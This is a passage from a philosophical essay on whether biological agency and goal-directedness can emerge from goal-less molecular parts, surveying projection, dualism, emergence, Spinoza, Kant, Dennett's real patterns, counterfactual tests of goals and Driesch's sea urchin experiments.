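# Whether agency can arise from parts that have no purposes, and whether it would then be natural

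## The question: can a thing with goals be made of things without goals?

A bacterium in water with more sugar on one side than the other will generally swim towards the sugar. Most people watching would say it is looking for food. But the bacterium is a collection of molecules, none of which is looking for anything. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman started from this case in *The Adjacent Possible* (2003). He wrote that we talk about the bacterium as if it acted on its own behalf, yet it is "just a bunch of molecules that hang together and do things to one another".

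Agency is the capacity to act for goals, and an agent is a system that has it. The philosophical problem is how a system could have this capacity if none of its parts do. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, describe an enduring conundrum in biology: life often looks purposeful, but modern physics and chemistry contain no goals. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod had earlier seen something close to a contradiction, since scientists had stopped appealing to ultimate goals, yet organisms have purposes.

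### Three claims that cannot all be true

The problem is easiest to see as a conflict between three claims, each of which has some appeal.

1. Some things really act for goals.
2. Everything that acts for goals consists wholly of parts without goals.
3. Whatever consists wholly of parts without goals has no goals.

The contradiction takes two lines:

- Take anything that acts for goals, as claim 1 allows; by claim 2, it consists wholly of parts without goals.
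- By claim 3, it therefore has no goals, although it acts for goals.

Any two of the claims are consistent with each other, so it is enough to give up one.

The appeal of claim 1 comes from watching living things. In the late 1950s the biologist David Rogers filmed a human white blood cell, a neutrophil, as it crawled between red blood cells after a single bacterium, followed its zigzags and finally engulfed it. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, remarks that it is nearly impossible to watch the film without seeing a predator and its prey. Claim 2 has chemistry behind it: analysis of a cell turns up molecules and ions and nothing else. Claim 3 is less obvious, but Ball spells out the reasoning that leads people to it. If the causes of everything in biology run from the bottom up, and molecules have no purposes, then purposes higher up seem to be an illusion. (Ball himself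 thinks the inference fails.)

Claim 2 requires only that there be some level of division, such as that of molecules, at which no part has a goal. Neutrophils, which are parts of a human being, may have goals of their own, but that would not refute the claim. A part has no goals if no statement about what it is for is literally true of it when taken alone. An enzyme in a liver cell may be there in order to break down alcohol, but it still counts as a part without goals, because the same enzyme in a test tube is not there for the sake of anything it needs or seeks.

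Bourrat and Barron offer a rough test for telling wholes from parts, which is whether a thing moved to a random place within its normal environment can still maintain itself and reproduce. A free-living cell passes, but a human gene fails because the cell copies it only when it is in the right position among the machinery for replication. They argue that a thing that fails is a poor candidate for having goals, and that anyone who says it has them is probably attributing the whole's goals to a part. They also state that passing the test makes something only a candidate.

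### Which claim to give up

Someone who denies claim 1 holds that purpose is a projection. On this view, the bacterium really swims, but its goal exists only in our way of describing it. Biologists have a separate word, teleonomy, for behaving as if one had a goal, whereas teleology means actually having one. Many people would say that bacteria only seem to have goals but would not say it of themselves. Human beings consist of molecules too, so a projection view that makes an exception for people still leaves unexplained how a thing with goals can be made of things without them.

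Dualism accepts that agents have real goals but denies claim 2. It says that agents contain or depend on something non-physical. Descartes held that the human mind is a non-material substance. Vitalism, the biological form of dualism, claimed that living things in general have a special ingredient. Whatever the non-physical part is, it must itself have goals. Otherwise the agent would still be made wholly of parts without goals, and claim 3 would still apply.

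One can deny claim 2 without adding anything non-physical by saying that the parts were small agents all along. Bourrat and Barron report a growing literature that treats cells and tissues as genuine agents, whose best-known champion is the biologist Michael Levin. But cells are made of molecules, so this view alone does not refute claim 2. To escape the contradiction, there would have to be at least some agency at every level.

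Finally, one can deny claim 3 and take the emergence view, which says that the right arrangement of parts without goals has a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* places emergence between extreme forms of dualism, which hold that some things don't depend on their physical parts, and reductionism, which denies that wholes have any autonomy from their parts. *The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena* describes a similar choice in biology, between treating agency as a mere consequence of an organism's physiology, and so only apparent, and treating it as something extra. Emergentists hope that configurations of ordinary matter can produce this something extra.

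### What counts as an agent

Agency in the sense of claim 1 need not involve consciousness or any ability to think about one's goals. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition by the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh. They define agency, without mentioning a mind, as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, the philosopher Fermín Fulda reserves the word "agent" for systems whose goals are intrinsic, meaning that the system itself determines them. Thermostats and guided missiles also pursue goals, but theirs are derived from a designer. On the broader usage, anything that acts for goals is an agent, and some agents have intrinsic goals while others have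 derived ones.

"Agent" has several established meanings, and people in this debate sometimes shift between them. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, distinguishes four of them.

- A **minimal agent** does something, as opposed to having something happen to it. A rat that moves its paw towards a lever is doing something; a rat whose paw an experimenter moves is not. The difference is whether the immediate cause of the movement lies inside the animal.
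- An **intelligent agent**, a notion from artificial intelligence, senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. Thermostats qualify, and so do virtually all organisms.
- A **rational agent**, a notion from economics, chooses consistently enough to behave as if it were maximising some quantity. If it takes A over B and B over C, for instance, it also takes A over C.
- An **intentional agent** acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions.

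The bacterium is a minimal and an intelligent agent, but hardly anyone thinks it is an intentional one. The agents in claim 1 must be more than minimal, because a heart beats from internal causes whether or not it has a goal, but they can be much less than intentional. The concept of an intelligent agent comes closest to describing them, though Okasha points out that it also covers parts of organisms, such as the immune system, and so does not capture the autonomy that seems to set whole organisms apart.

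Some authors reject this broad use of the word. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told Quanta Magazine that "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about one another's intentions, beliefs and deliberation, and that it is unclear how to extend it to creatures to which those concepts do not apply. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) go further and call the idea of organismal agency theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. Sultan, whose work they criticize, replied that by agency she means physical outcomes of natural processes, which express neither conscious desire nor intentionality. Fulda answers that biological agency is a theoretical term and was never an analysis of the everyday one.

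This disagreement is partly about a word, but the puzzle remains because the three claims are about goals, and DiFrisco accepts that organisms are goal-directed in some sense. He thinks their goal-directedness is an adaptation produced by natural selection. He and Sultan also disagree about whether goals explain anything that selection and mechanism don't.

### Goal-directedness and teleological explanation

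The usual way to tell whether a system has a goal is to look for persistence and plasticity in its behaviour. Persistence is reaching the same end despite disturbances, and plasticity is reaching it from different starting points or by different routes. In Fulda's example, a cheetah is chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if it had run straight on, the cheetah would have done the same. This whole pattern of what the cheetah would have done matters, even though much of it never happens in any one chase. Whether persistence and plasticity are enough is disputed. A marble let go anywhere on the side of a bowl also ends up at the bottom, but few people want to say that it was trying to get there.

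A teleological explanation cites what something is for, or the goal it serves. "The bacterium swims up the gradient in order to get glucose" is one. Fulda gives the general form as follows: a system S does φ in order to ψ in circumstances C, where φ is the means and ψ the goal. Such an explanation commits us to two statements about what would have happened otherwise, both subject to the proviso "other things being equal":

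- if reaching ψ had required some different action φ\*, S would have done φ\*;
- if S had had a different goal ψ\*, which called for φ\*, S would have done φ\*.

A causal explanation of the same swim describes how the movement came about and implies that it would not have occurred without its cause. The teleological explanation uses the goal to explain why this movement occurred rather than another. It also provides a standard for judging the movement. A bacterium that swims away from glucose when it needs it has done the wrong thing, which is not true of a molecule that drifts away from glucose. Fulda holds that both explanations can be true of one event. People who think we project purpose onto things will accept the causal explanation and treat the teleological one as shorthand.

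### Weak and strong emergence

The claim that a whole has a property its parts lack is very weak by itself. A hard sphere can roll although its atoms cannot, and this is not mysterious. People who deny claim 3 disagree with one another about how the property of the whole relates to the parts.

A weakly emergent property is one that the parts lack but that their arrangement determines and could explain. The standard illustration is the cellular automaton, which both Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, and Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, use. It is a grid of squares, each of which switches on or off by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. In the Game of Life, one such automaton, some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, although no square moves. Chalmers points out that someone who knew only the rules might well not expect gliders,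 but could deduce them from the rules and the starting position with enough calculation. His definition requires the property to be unexpected, which makes weak emergence depend partly on the observer; the definition above does not require this.

A property is strongly emergent if no knowledge of the parts and their arrangement would explain it. The philosopher C. D. Broad gave the classic statement in 1925. He considered a whole made of parts A, B and C in arrangement R. Its characteristic properties are emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in other arrangements. Broad added that A, B and C in arrangement R always have those properties. Unlike a dualism that adds an ingredient, strong emergence requires nothing in the whole beyond its arranged parts, but it does require extra laws of nature to connect the arrangement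 with the new property.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain but could not see colour would still be unable to deduce what seeing red is like. He expects that everything in biology can be deduced from the physical facts together with the facts about consciousness. If he is right, the agency of a bacterium that has no experiences is at most weakly emergent.

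### Three meanings of "natural"

Most participants want agency to come out as natural, and the word covers at least three requirements.

Agents could be natural in three senses. In the first, they are natural if they consist only of physical constituents. In the second, they are natural if all their effects have sufficient physical causes. This requirement follows from the causal completeness of physics, the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. People have this requirement in mind when they find it mysterious that an organism as a whole should cause anything. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, note that many regard the idea of such causation as at odds with physicalism, and argue that it need not be. In the third sense, agency is natural if one can explain it without using agent words such as "goal", "seek" or "in order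 to".

The answers come apart, as the table shows.

| View of agency | Only physical constituents? | No effects without a sufficient physical cause? | Explainable without agent words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Yes, for the organism; there is no agency besides | Yes | Yes |
| Dualism | No | Usually no | No |
| Parts as small agents | Yes, if the small agents are physical | Depends on what they do | No |
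| Weak emergence, with goals as useful shorthand | Yes | Yes | Yes, in principle |
| Weak emergence, with goals as indispensable | Yes | Yes | Each movement, yes; the pattern, no |
| Strong emergence | Yes | Usually no | No |

The "usually" for strong emergence allows for a case Chalmers describes, in which a new quality appears but has no effect on anything physical. Such a quality would meet the causal requirement but not the explanatory one. It would be of little use to a theory of agency, though, because agents are supposed to do things.

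Both versions of weak emergence have defenders. Bourrat and Barron say that physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything an organism does, and that talk of goals is useful because it is brief and suggests hypotheses. They suspect that claims of irreducibility often tacitly assume something incompatible with physicalism. Fulda agrees that agents are physically constituted and that nothing outside physics moves the molecules, but he denies that the causal account is enough. He argues that it explains how the bacterium reached the glucose this time but leaves out that the bacterium would have tried another response if this one had failed.

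Fulda nonetheless calls his view naturalistic, because he uses a different standard of explanation. He counts a thing as natural if it has a place in the causal structure of the physical world and a scientific theory cannot do without the concept of it. He compares agency with viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow. Honey, water and milk differ greatly in their molecules, and fluid dynamics describes their viscosity with concepts that have no molecular counterpart, yet no one thinks viscosity is supernatural. The fact that biology cannot do without the concept of a goal would therefore count in favour of agency being natural by Fulda's standard, but against it by the standard that requires explanations without agent words.

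## Whether purpose is found in nature or read into it

People who call purpose a projection usually both explain why human beings see purposes in the world and deny that there are any. The explanation could be right even if purposes do exist, so the two claims need separate arguments.

### Spinoza, Monod and the word "teleonomy"

Both claims appear in the appendix to the first part of Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677). Spinoza starts from two premises he thinks everyone must admit. People are born ignorant of the causes of things, and they want their own advantage and know that they want it. He concludes that they always act for an end, and that when they ask why something happened, they want to hear what it was for. If nobody can tell them, they consider what would have led them to do such a thing themselves. They also find many useful things around them, such as eyes for seeing, plants for food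 and the sun for light. They know that they did not make these things, so they infer that some ruler of nature with a mind like theirs made them for human use.

The denial rests on Spinoza's view that everything follows from God's nature by necessity. He concludes that nature has no end set before it and that "all final causes are nothing but human ...". (A final cause is the purpose for which something happens.) His best-known example is a stone that falls from a roof and kills a man. Believers in ends say that it fell in order to kill him. If someone answers that it happened because the wind was blowing and the man was walking by, the believers ask why the wind was blowing just then. They keep asking for the causes of causes until their opponent takes refuge in the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the sanctuary of ignorance".

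Spinoza's example of the stone shows how bad an explanation by purposes can be, but it is a much weaker objection to saying that a cheetah has a goal. Spinoza's opponents thought that God had arranged nature for human benefit, whereas a biologist who says that a cheetah is running to catch a gazelle is attributing the goal to the cheetah itself. Necessity doesn't settle whether something has a goal either. Every click of a thermostat may follow necessarily from what came before, but the thermostat still turns the heating on when the room gets cold, so anyone who doubts that it has a goal needs a reason other than necessity. An account of how the belief in purposes arose cannot refute the belief, because people sometimes reach true beliefs in poor ways.

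Three centuries later Monod made the rejection of purposes a rule of scientific method. Bourrat and Barron quote his "postulate of objectivity", according to which there is no plan and "no intention in the universe". In *Chance and Necessity* (1970), Monod admitted that this was strictly a postulate, because no experiment could show that nothing anywhere pursues an end, but he thought science could not do without it. Such a rule guides the search for explanations, but it is not evidence that a bacterium has no goal. Monod did not treat it as evidence, since he held that biologists must recognise the purposive character of organisms in order to be objective.

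Biologists therefore wanted a way to talk about ends that kept to the rule. Colin Pittendrigh had introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 for the end-directedness of living things, to avoid suggesting that the end itself causes the behaviour, and Monod adopted it. Desmond and Huneman's *The Ontology of Organismic Agency* quotes the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who wrote in 1961 that an individual's actions, so far as they depend on its genetic code, are no more and no less purposive than those of a suitably programmed computer.

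It has never been quite clear whether the new vocabulary denies that organisms have goals or explains those goals in scientifically acceptable terms. *Agential thinking* (Veit 2021) reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett found the same ambiguity in a remark Karl Marx made in 1861, that Darwin had dealt a death blow to teleology in natural science and had also explained its rational meaning empirically. This can be taken to mean that we should stop talking about purposes, or that we may continue now that we know where they come from. If "teleonomy" means behaving only *as if* one had a goal, then using the word assumes the projection view without supporting it.

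### Kant: purposes we cannot help ascribing

In *Critique of Judgment* §§75-77 (1790), Immanuel Kant takes a position between finding purposes in nature and making them up. He asserts that human minds are built so that we can make sense of certain things in nature only by thinking of a cause that acts on intentions. He does not assert that these things could have come only from such a cause. He says that we add the concept of purpose in thought, as a guide to studying organisms, and do not observe purposes in nature.

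He also thinks that we cannot give up the concept. He considers it absurd to hope for another Newton who will explain how even a blade of grass arises from laws that no intention has arranged. But he adds that it would be presumptuous to claim that no such mechanism lies hidden in nature. He calls the principle of purpose regulative, meaning that it directs our inquiries, rather than constitutive, which would mean that it describes what objects are like. He also did not intend it as an excuse for neglecting mechanics. In the section that follows in the older English translation, *Kant's Critique of Judgement*, he writes that appealing to a designer adds nothing to our knowledge of nature, because we do not know how such a being would act.

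Kant illustrates why we need the concept of purpose with a regular hexagon drawn in sand. As Desmond and Huneman reconstruct the argument, the laws of motion allow the hexagon, but they allow any number of other figures equally well. Among all possible hexagons, those with equal sides make up a vanishingly small share (a set of measure zero). We therefore suppose that someone had the concept of a regular hexagon and drew one. An eye poses the same problem, because its many parts obey laws that are independent of one another, yet a small change in one part would stop the eye from seeing. Mechanics can describe what each part does, but the fit between the parts remains an accident unless we explain it by the idea of sight. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we understand mechanical causation as running from the parts to the whole, so we can understand a whole that determines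 its own parts only by analogy with design, where an idea of the whole comes first.

Veit objects that Darwin did what Kant had called absurd. Kant compares purpose only with processes that favour no outcome over another. Natural selection has no intentions, but it favours eyes that see over eyes that do not, so design and luck are no longer the only options.

Desmond and Huneman defend a version of Kant's position that they think survives Darwin. Many behavioural ecologists treat organisms as if they were maximising fitness. For them, explanations that cite an organism's goals are shorthand for selection, refer to nothing real, and could be replaced without loss. Walsh and others hold that such explanations refer to real purposes and cannot be replaced. Desmond and Huneman agree with Walsh that they are irreplaceable, but deny that they add agency to the "furniture" of the world. In their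 view, rational beings cannot avoid seeing organisms as agents.

Desmond and Huneman's case rests partly on how organisms respond to new environments. Suppose selection favoured some response in environment E, and the environment then changes to E\*, which no ancestor encountered. Some organisms will produce a different response that happens to suit E\*. If selection shaped the organism only for E, this looks like a coincidence, and the organism's goal seems to explain it better. Someone who relies on selection can answer that selection also favours flexibility, and that E and E\* count as one selective environment if the same varying cues occur in both. Desmond and Huneman accept that this answer may work and take no stand on whether selection can ultimately explain such responses.

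Their argument then depends mostly on a claim about reason itself. They say that any finite reason, even one with the computing power of the largest supercomputer, would need goal concepts to understand organisms, and that a purely causal account might predict equally well or better without giving understanding. Their view therefore differs from the simpler one that seeing goals is an evolved habit we could drop. But if the causal account predicts everything and we need goals only for understanding, a defender of projection can fairly reply that we are still projecting goals, even if we can't avoid it. Showing that goals are more than a projection requires finding something in the organism that makes it right or wrong to ascribe them.

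### How readily people see purposes

Psychologists have shown that people ascribe purposes freely. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a silent film of about two and a half minutes for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move about and go in and out of a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts like a door. They showed the film to 34 undergraduates and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story.

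In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked 80 physical scientists at leading American universities to judge one-sentence explanations as true or false. Some had about three seconds per sentence and others had no time limit. The test sentences gave false purposes for natural things, for example that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. The hurried scientists accepted a little under a third of these, more than the unhurried scientists did. Undergraduates and other educated adults also accepted more of them under time pressure, and accepted more than the scientists overall. The hurried scientists still did well on control sentences, so they had not just become careless. In a further study, humanities scholars did about as well as the scientists, which suggests that long education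 reduces the tendency to accept such explanations but that scientific training in particular does not.

These results support Spinoza's explanation of why people see purposes. Trained adults still seem inclined to explain things by what they are for, though they correct this when they have time. The results also weaken one kind of evidence for goals in nature. Nearly everyone who watches Rogers's film of a neutrophil sees a hunter, but nearly everyone saw characters in Heider and Simmel's film too, so the impression alone is little evidence that the neutrophil has a goal.

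These findings do not support denying that purposes exist. Mistakenly seeing purpose in some cases is no evidence that it is absent from all of them. To score people's answers, Kelemen and her colleagues had to assume that some purpose explanations are true and others false, and such studies include true ones among the controls, such as that children wear gloves in winter to keep their hands warm. Even the triangles' movements had a purpose behind them, but it belonged to Heider and Simmel, who had planned every movement, and not to the triangles, as viewers thought.

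### The observer has goals too

If purposes exist only in how an observer describes things, there has to be an observer to describe them. Spinoza argues that people read ends into nature because they themselves act for ends. If human ends were also merely read in, his explanation would lose its starting premise.

The difficulty is worst for those who call goals a useful fiction. They say biologists talk about goals because it helps them predict what organisms will do. But this explains the biologists' talk by a goal, which is prediction. If no explanation by goals is literally true, this one isn't either, and those who hold this view need some other account of why people keep using the fiction.

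One reply is to deny that people have goals either. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg, whom Veit quotes, holds that if physics fixes all the facts, it rules out purposes in biology, in human affairs and even in human thought. Projecting purposes onto nature would then be another brain process with no aim. This view is not outright contradictory, but Rosenberg must give up ordinary talk of researchers trying to find the truth or writing to persuade, or restate it without mentioning purposes.

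Taken alone, the argument establishes goals only for whatever does the projecting, which means human beings and perhaps some animals that treat others as having goals. If people have goals, it does not follow that their single-celled ancestors had some too, even to a lesser degree. DiFrisco and Gawne make this point well by comparing goals to flight. Birds can fly, but saying that their wingless dinosaur ancestors could also fly a little explains nothing.

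So the fact that we have goals does not show that a bacterium has them, but the argument does remove one objection to the idea. Someone who accepts that human observers have goals, and does not want to credit them with a non-physical part, can no longer say that a bacterium has no goals *because* its molecules have none. Whether it has goals has to depend on what it does and what it would do in other circumstances.

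### What the cheetah would have done

The philosopher Scott Sehon, and Walsh after him, held that a teleological explanation commits us to claims about what would have happened otherwise, and Fulda builds on both. When the cheetah in his example turns left to follow the gazelle, Fulda calls the turn hypothetically necessary, meaning that the cheetah has to turn left in those circumstances to catch the gazelle.

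Fulda describes this as a kind of experiment, in which one can change either the circumstances or the goal while keeping the other fixed. If the explanation is right, the cheetah's movement should change with either. The table gives his three cases and adds two in which the goal changes.

| The cheetah's goal | What the gazelle does | What the cheetah would do |
|---|---|---|
| Catch the gazelle | Jumps left | Turn left |
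| Catch the gazelle | Jumps right | Turn right |
| Catch the gazelle | Runs straight on | Run straight on |
| Protect a cub behind it | Jumps left | Turn back |
| Rest after a meal | Jumps left | Stay where it is |

All of this assumes that other things are equal. A cheetah with a broken leg would not turn, but that would not show that it didn't want to eat.

None of this competes with a causal explanation of the turn, in which light from the gazelle reaches the cheetah's eyes and nerves carry signals from there to its muscles. That physical process makes the statements in the table true.

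The same test rules out many false purposes. If the man had walked on the other side of the street, Spinoza's stone would have landed in the same place, so it did not fall in order to kill him. If animals had needed some other gas, trees would still have produced oxygen. If the disc had gone elsewhere, Heider and Simmel's large triangle would not have changed course unless they had redrawn its path. The purpose is again theirs, not the triangle's. The experiments show that people often misjudge such cases, and the test explains their mistake.

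The marble in a bowl is harder to rule out, because its path does change with its starting point. Desmond and Huneman exclude it by requiring that an agent be itself a cause of reaching its goal. The marble's path is a mathematical consequence of the forces on it, so a goal would explain nothing about it. They concede that nobody agrees on what it takes to be such a cause, and that some researchers have counted self-propelling oil droplets as agents. The table suggests another way to exclude the marble. One can change the cheetah's goal, for instance by feeding it, without changing the gazelle or the ground, but one can change where the marble ends up only by changing the bowl or the forces on it. This test would not exclude a thermostat, whose goal can be changed with a dial, but a thermostat does pursue a goal, if only a derived one.

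Desmond and Huneman are not persuaded that statements like those in the table make goals part of the world. On some accounts of causation, any dependence of the kind these statements describe counts as causal. They ask why it matters whether we call a goal real if having one is just a pattern of such dependences. They also point out that whether the relation looks causal can depend on how finely we describe the behaviour and the goal, but a real power of the animal should not depend on the description.

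This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks of a goal as an extra thing inside the cheetah, but it does little to support the projection view. The cheetah would have turned right if the gazelle had jumped right, and that would be a fact about the cheetah even if nobody had ever watched a chase. A defender of projection can accept all such facts and say that we supply only the word "goal". But then the only remaining disagreement is whether the word fits that pattern of facts.

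### Gliders and real patterns

Dennett distinguished three "stances" for predicting a system. From the physical stance, as Bourrat and Barron summarise it, one predicts from microphysical facts, and from the design stance, from what the system is built to do. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as having beliefs and desires and works out what it would be rational for it to do. Critics asked whether a system treated this way really has beliefs and desires. Dennett answered in "Real Patterns" (1991) by trying to say when a pattern is real, using an idea from the mathematics of information.

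One can always transmit a picture made of black and white dots by listing every dot. If the picture shows stripes, one can give a much shorter description: the width of the stripes and a list of the dots that don't fit. For Dennett, a pattern exists if there is some such shorter description. Whether there is one depends on the dots, so a pattern can exist even if no one has noticed it.

He illustrated this with gliders in Conway's Game of Life. At each step of the game, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off. A square that is off comes on if exactly three neighbours are on. A glider consists of five squares that are on. At each step two of them go off and two others come on, and after four steps the same shape reappears one square further along the diagonal.

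Suppose someone wants to know where a glider will be after 400 steps on a grid of 200 by 200 squares. Applying the rule means working out 40,000 squares at each step, or 16 million in all. Someone who has noticed that the glider moves one square diagonally every four steps can divide 400 by four and move it 100 squares along the diagonal. This answer will be wrong if another pattern is in the way, but the shortcut avoids almost all the calculation. Dennett argues that it could do so reliably only if there were a pattern in the grid for it to track.

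The glider example shows that there can be real patterns above the level of the squares, but it shows nothing about goals, because no one supposes that a glider wants to get to the corner. Dennett then points out that a computer can be built inside the Game of Life, and that a big enough arrangement of squares could play chess. An observer who recognised the chess player could predict a huge number of squares by asking what move would be best for its side. This description in terms of goals requires far less calculation than predicting the same squares by the rule, which would take an astronomical amount.

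Both sides of the debate have claimed Dennett. Bourrat and Barron read him as deflationary, holding that goal descriptions are justified because they help us predict and explain, and that using them does not commit anyone to intrinsic or irreducible purposes. They find it surprising that he later wrote an essay with Levin whose rhetoric suggests that living systems really have goals. Yet in 2017, in a passage that Veit quotes, he called the biosphere "utterly saturated with design, with purpose, with reasons". Dennett described his position as a mild realism, on which a goal is nothing more than a pattern, but the pattern exists whether or not anyone sees it. The first claim appeals to those who want no purposes in physics, and the second to those who say that agents are real.

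A short description in terms of a goal cannot be enough to make the goal real. "The marble wants to be at the bottom" is far shorter than a list of the positions of the marble's atoms, but so is "the marble rolls downhill", which mentions no goal. Dennett's argument supports a goal description only if that description does better than every short description without goals, not just better than a microphysical one. For the cheetah, it is hard to think of a goal-free description that does as well. "It runs towards the gazelle" comes close, but fails when the cheetah stalks, waits, or cuts a corner to meet the gazelle further on.

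Short descriptions can also mislead. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Veit sets out to defend, calls thinking in terms of little agents with agendas "something of a trap", because it is hard to stop once one has begun. Bourrat and Barron give the example of worker bees. Biologists used to believe that the workers' role was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, but the workers collectively control her. This is a warning about describing things in terms of goals, but it also counts against the idea that goals are only a manner of speaking, because biologists learned by studying bees that the old description was wrong.

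### Which goal is it?

Even if some systems have goals, we still have to say which ones. Okasha objects that a system's actual behaviour leaves its goal, if it has one, heavily underdetermined. DiFrisco and Gawne develop this objection by applying the test of persistence and plasticity. Multicellular organisms end up dead from all sorts of starting points and despite all sorts of disturbances, yet no one thinks death is their goal. Many living things also tend robustly to stay in contact with the ground. And if a stem cell is supposed to have the goal of becoming a specialised cell, was its goal to die when it dies instead? Saying that a system did something because that was its goal explains nothing unless something other than the outcome determines the goal.

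This is the most serious objection to real goals in nature, because someone can accept the facts about behaviour and still deny that they pick out one goal. DiFrisco and Gawne think that, outside the few species with complex minds, only natural selection could determine which goal a system has. But some candidate goals can be ruled out without it, because the counterfactual account considers what a system would do if someone put an obstacle in its way, while Okasha speaks of *actual* behaviour.

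Death is a poor candidate for an animal's goal, because an animal kept from dying in one way does not look for another. If it is cured of disease, protected from predators and fed, it lives longer. If something blocks its path to food, however, it looks for a way round. Organisms reliably die because many things can kill them, and for most of their lives they resist all of these. Similarly, a falling cat that lands on a table does not try to get past it to be nearer the ground. William James made the contrast in 1890 with iron filings and Romeo. Filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card placed in between, whereas Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet.

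DiFrisco and Gawne themselves mention an apparent counterexample. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they suffer anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon afterwards. Their behaviour alone might suggest that they seek death, but males that experimenters kept from mating survived longer. If death had been their goal, they should have looked for another way to die, and evidently they did not.

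The method also works for much simpler creatures. *Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled organism that anchors itself to surfaces in ponds. Fulda cites experiments from 2019 in which it responded to lasting irritation with a non-random sequence of avoidance behaviours. It may bend away, reverse the beat of its tiny hairs, contract, and finally let go and swim off. Each of these responses could end the irritation, and *Stentor* tends to go on to another when one has failed. If its goal were to contract, it would have no reason to do anything more after contracting.

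Having several goals at once need not be a problem either. Bourrat and Barron observe that one could equally well say a cheetah's goal is to catch prey or to produce offspring, depending on the timescale considered. These answers are compatible if catching prey is a means to having offspring.

In some cases, though, no intervention on behaviour can settle what an organism's goal is. Some insects that normally lay their eggs in water also lay them on panes of glass and the bonnets of cars. One can say that such an insect is trying to lay its eggs in water and has made a mistake, or that its goal is to lay them on anything flat that reflects light in a certain way and it has succeeded. An experimenter could offer it a hundred different surfaces, and its behaviour might fit both descriptions every time. The descriptions differ on whether the insect has gone wrong, and its responses do not supply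 a standard for deciding that. Dennett allowed that, similarly, two interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires might fit equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

A defender of projection can still say that in cases like this we choose the goal. This is much weaker than claiming that every goal exists only in our descriptions, since the experiments rule out death as the goal for *Antechinus* and contraction as the goal for *Stentor*. What the insect's ancestors were selected for, or what it and its kind need to survive, might still settle which goal it has.

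## The charge that real purposes require dualism

Many people suspect that if some goals are facts about organisms, and not just ways of describing them, then something non-physical must be involved. Fulda notes that scientists have long distrusted real goals because they associate them with vitalism or with the idea that future events cause present ones. The suspicion can be stated as an argument in five steps.

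1. Some things really have purposes.
2. A complete description of the world in the language of physics mentions no purposes.
3. No combination of physical words means the same as an agent word such as "goal" or "in order to".
4. A complete physical description therefore leaves out something real about agents.
5. Agents therefore contain or depend on something non-physical.

Dualists accept the conclusion. Critics of real purposes usually run the argument backwards: they find the conclusion absurd and so reject step 1.

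Steps 2 and 3 are plausible. The New Atlantis' *What Do Organisms Mean?* points out that even molecular biologists constantly use words such as "stimulus", "signal" and "adapt", which go well beyond the vocabulary of physics and chemistry. The problem is the inference from step 4 to step 5, because a description can leave out a fact about things without leaving out any of the things. A guest list may name every guest but not mention that two of them are cousins. Likewise, if agent words have no physical translation, a physical description may leave out a way of classifying what it describes without missing an ingredient.

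Physics has vocabularies that do not translate into one another, and nobody concludes from this that the world contains an extra ingredient. Viscosity was one of Fulda's examples. Another is superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists need both a theory that explains it by the pairing of electrons and the Ginzburg-Landau theory, which describes the large-scale behaviour in its own terms and largely leaves out what the electrons are doing.

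A dualist could repair the argument by basing it on explanation instead of translation. If no arrangement of physical parts could do what agents do, then physics would need more than new vocabulary, though it might need an extra law of nature, as in strong emergence, rather than an extra thing. This version of the argument requires evidence about organisms, which an analysis of words cannot supply. The German embryologist Hans Driesch believed he had found such evidence in sea urchins.

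### Driesch's sea urchins

In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one of the two cells of an early frog embryo with a hot needle. The surviving cell developed into roughly half an embryo, which suggested that an embryo is like a machine in which each part already has its job. In 1891 Driesch separated the cells of two-celled sea urchin embryos by shaking them in seawater, and he expected to get half-larvae. At first each cell divided as if its partner were still there and formed an open half-sphere. Then the half-spheres closed up and developed into whole larvae that were smaller than normal. Single cells from four-celled embryos could do the same. Embryos could also develop normally after he squeezed them between glass plates, which moved their nuclei to unusual places.

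Driesch treated a cell's fate as a function of the size of the whole system, the cell's relative position in it, and a further factor, E. Size and position alone do not explain why a cell in a given place forms gut rather than skeleton, so E had to explain this.

In *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908), he argued that E could not be a machine, by which he meant a specific arrangement of different physical parts. A machine that directed development would have to be complete in the whole embryo and in each piece an experimenter might separate, but no machine stays the same machine when half of it is removed. He also argued that, because all the eggs in an ovary descend from one cell, the machine would have to divide repeatedly and still be whole each time.

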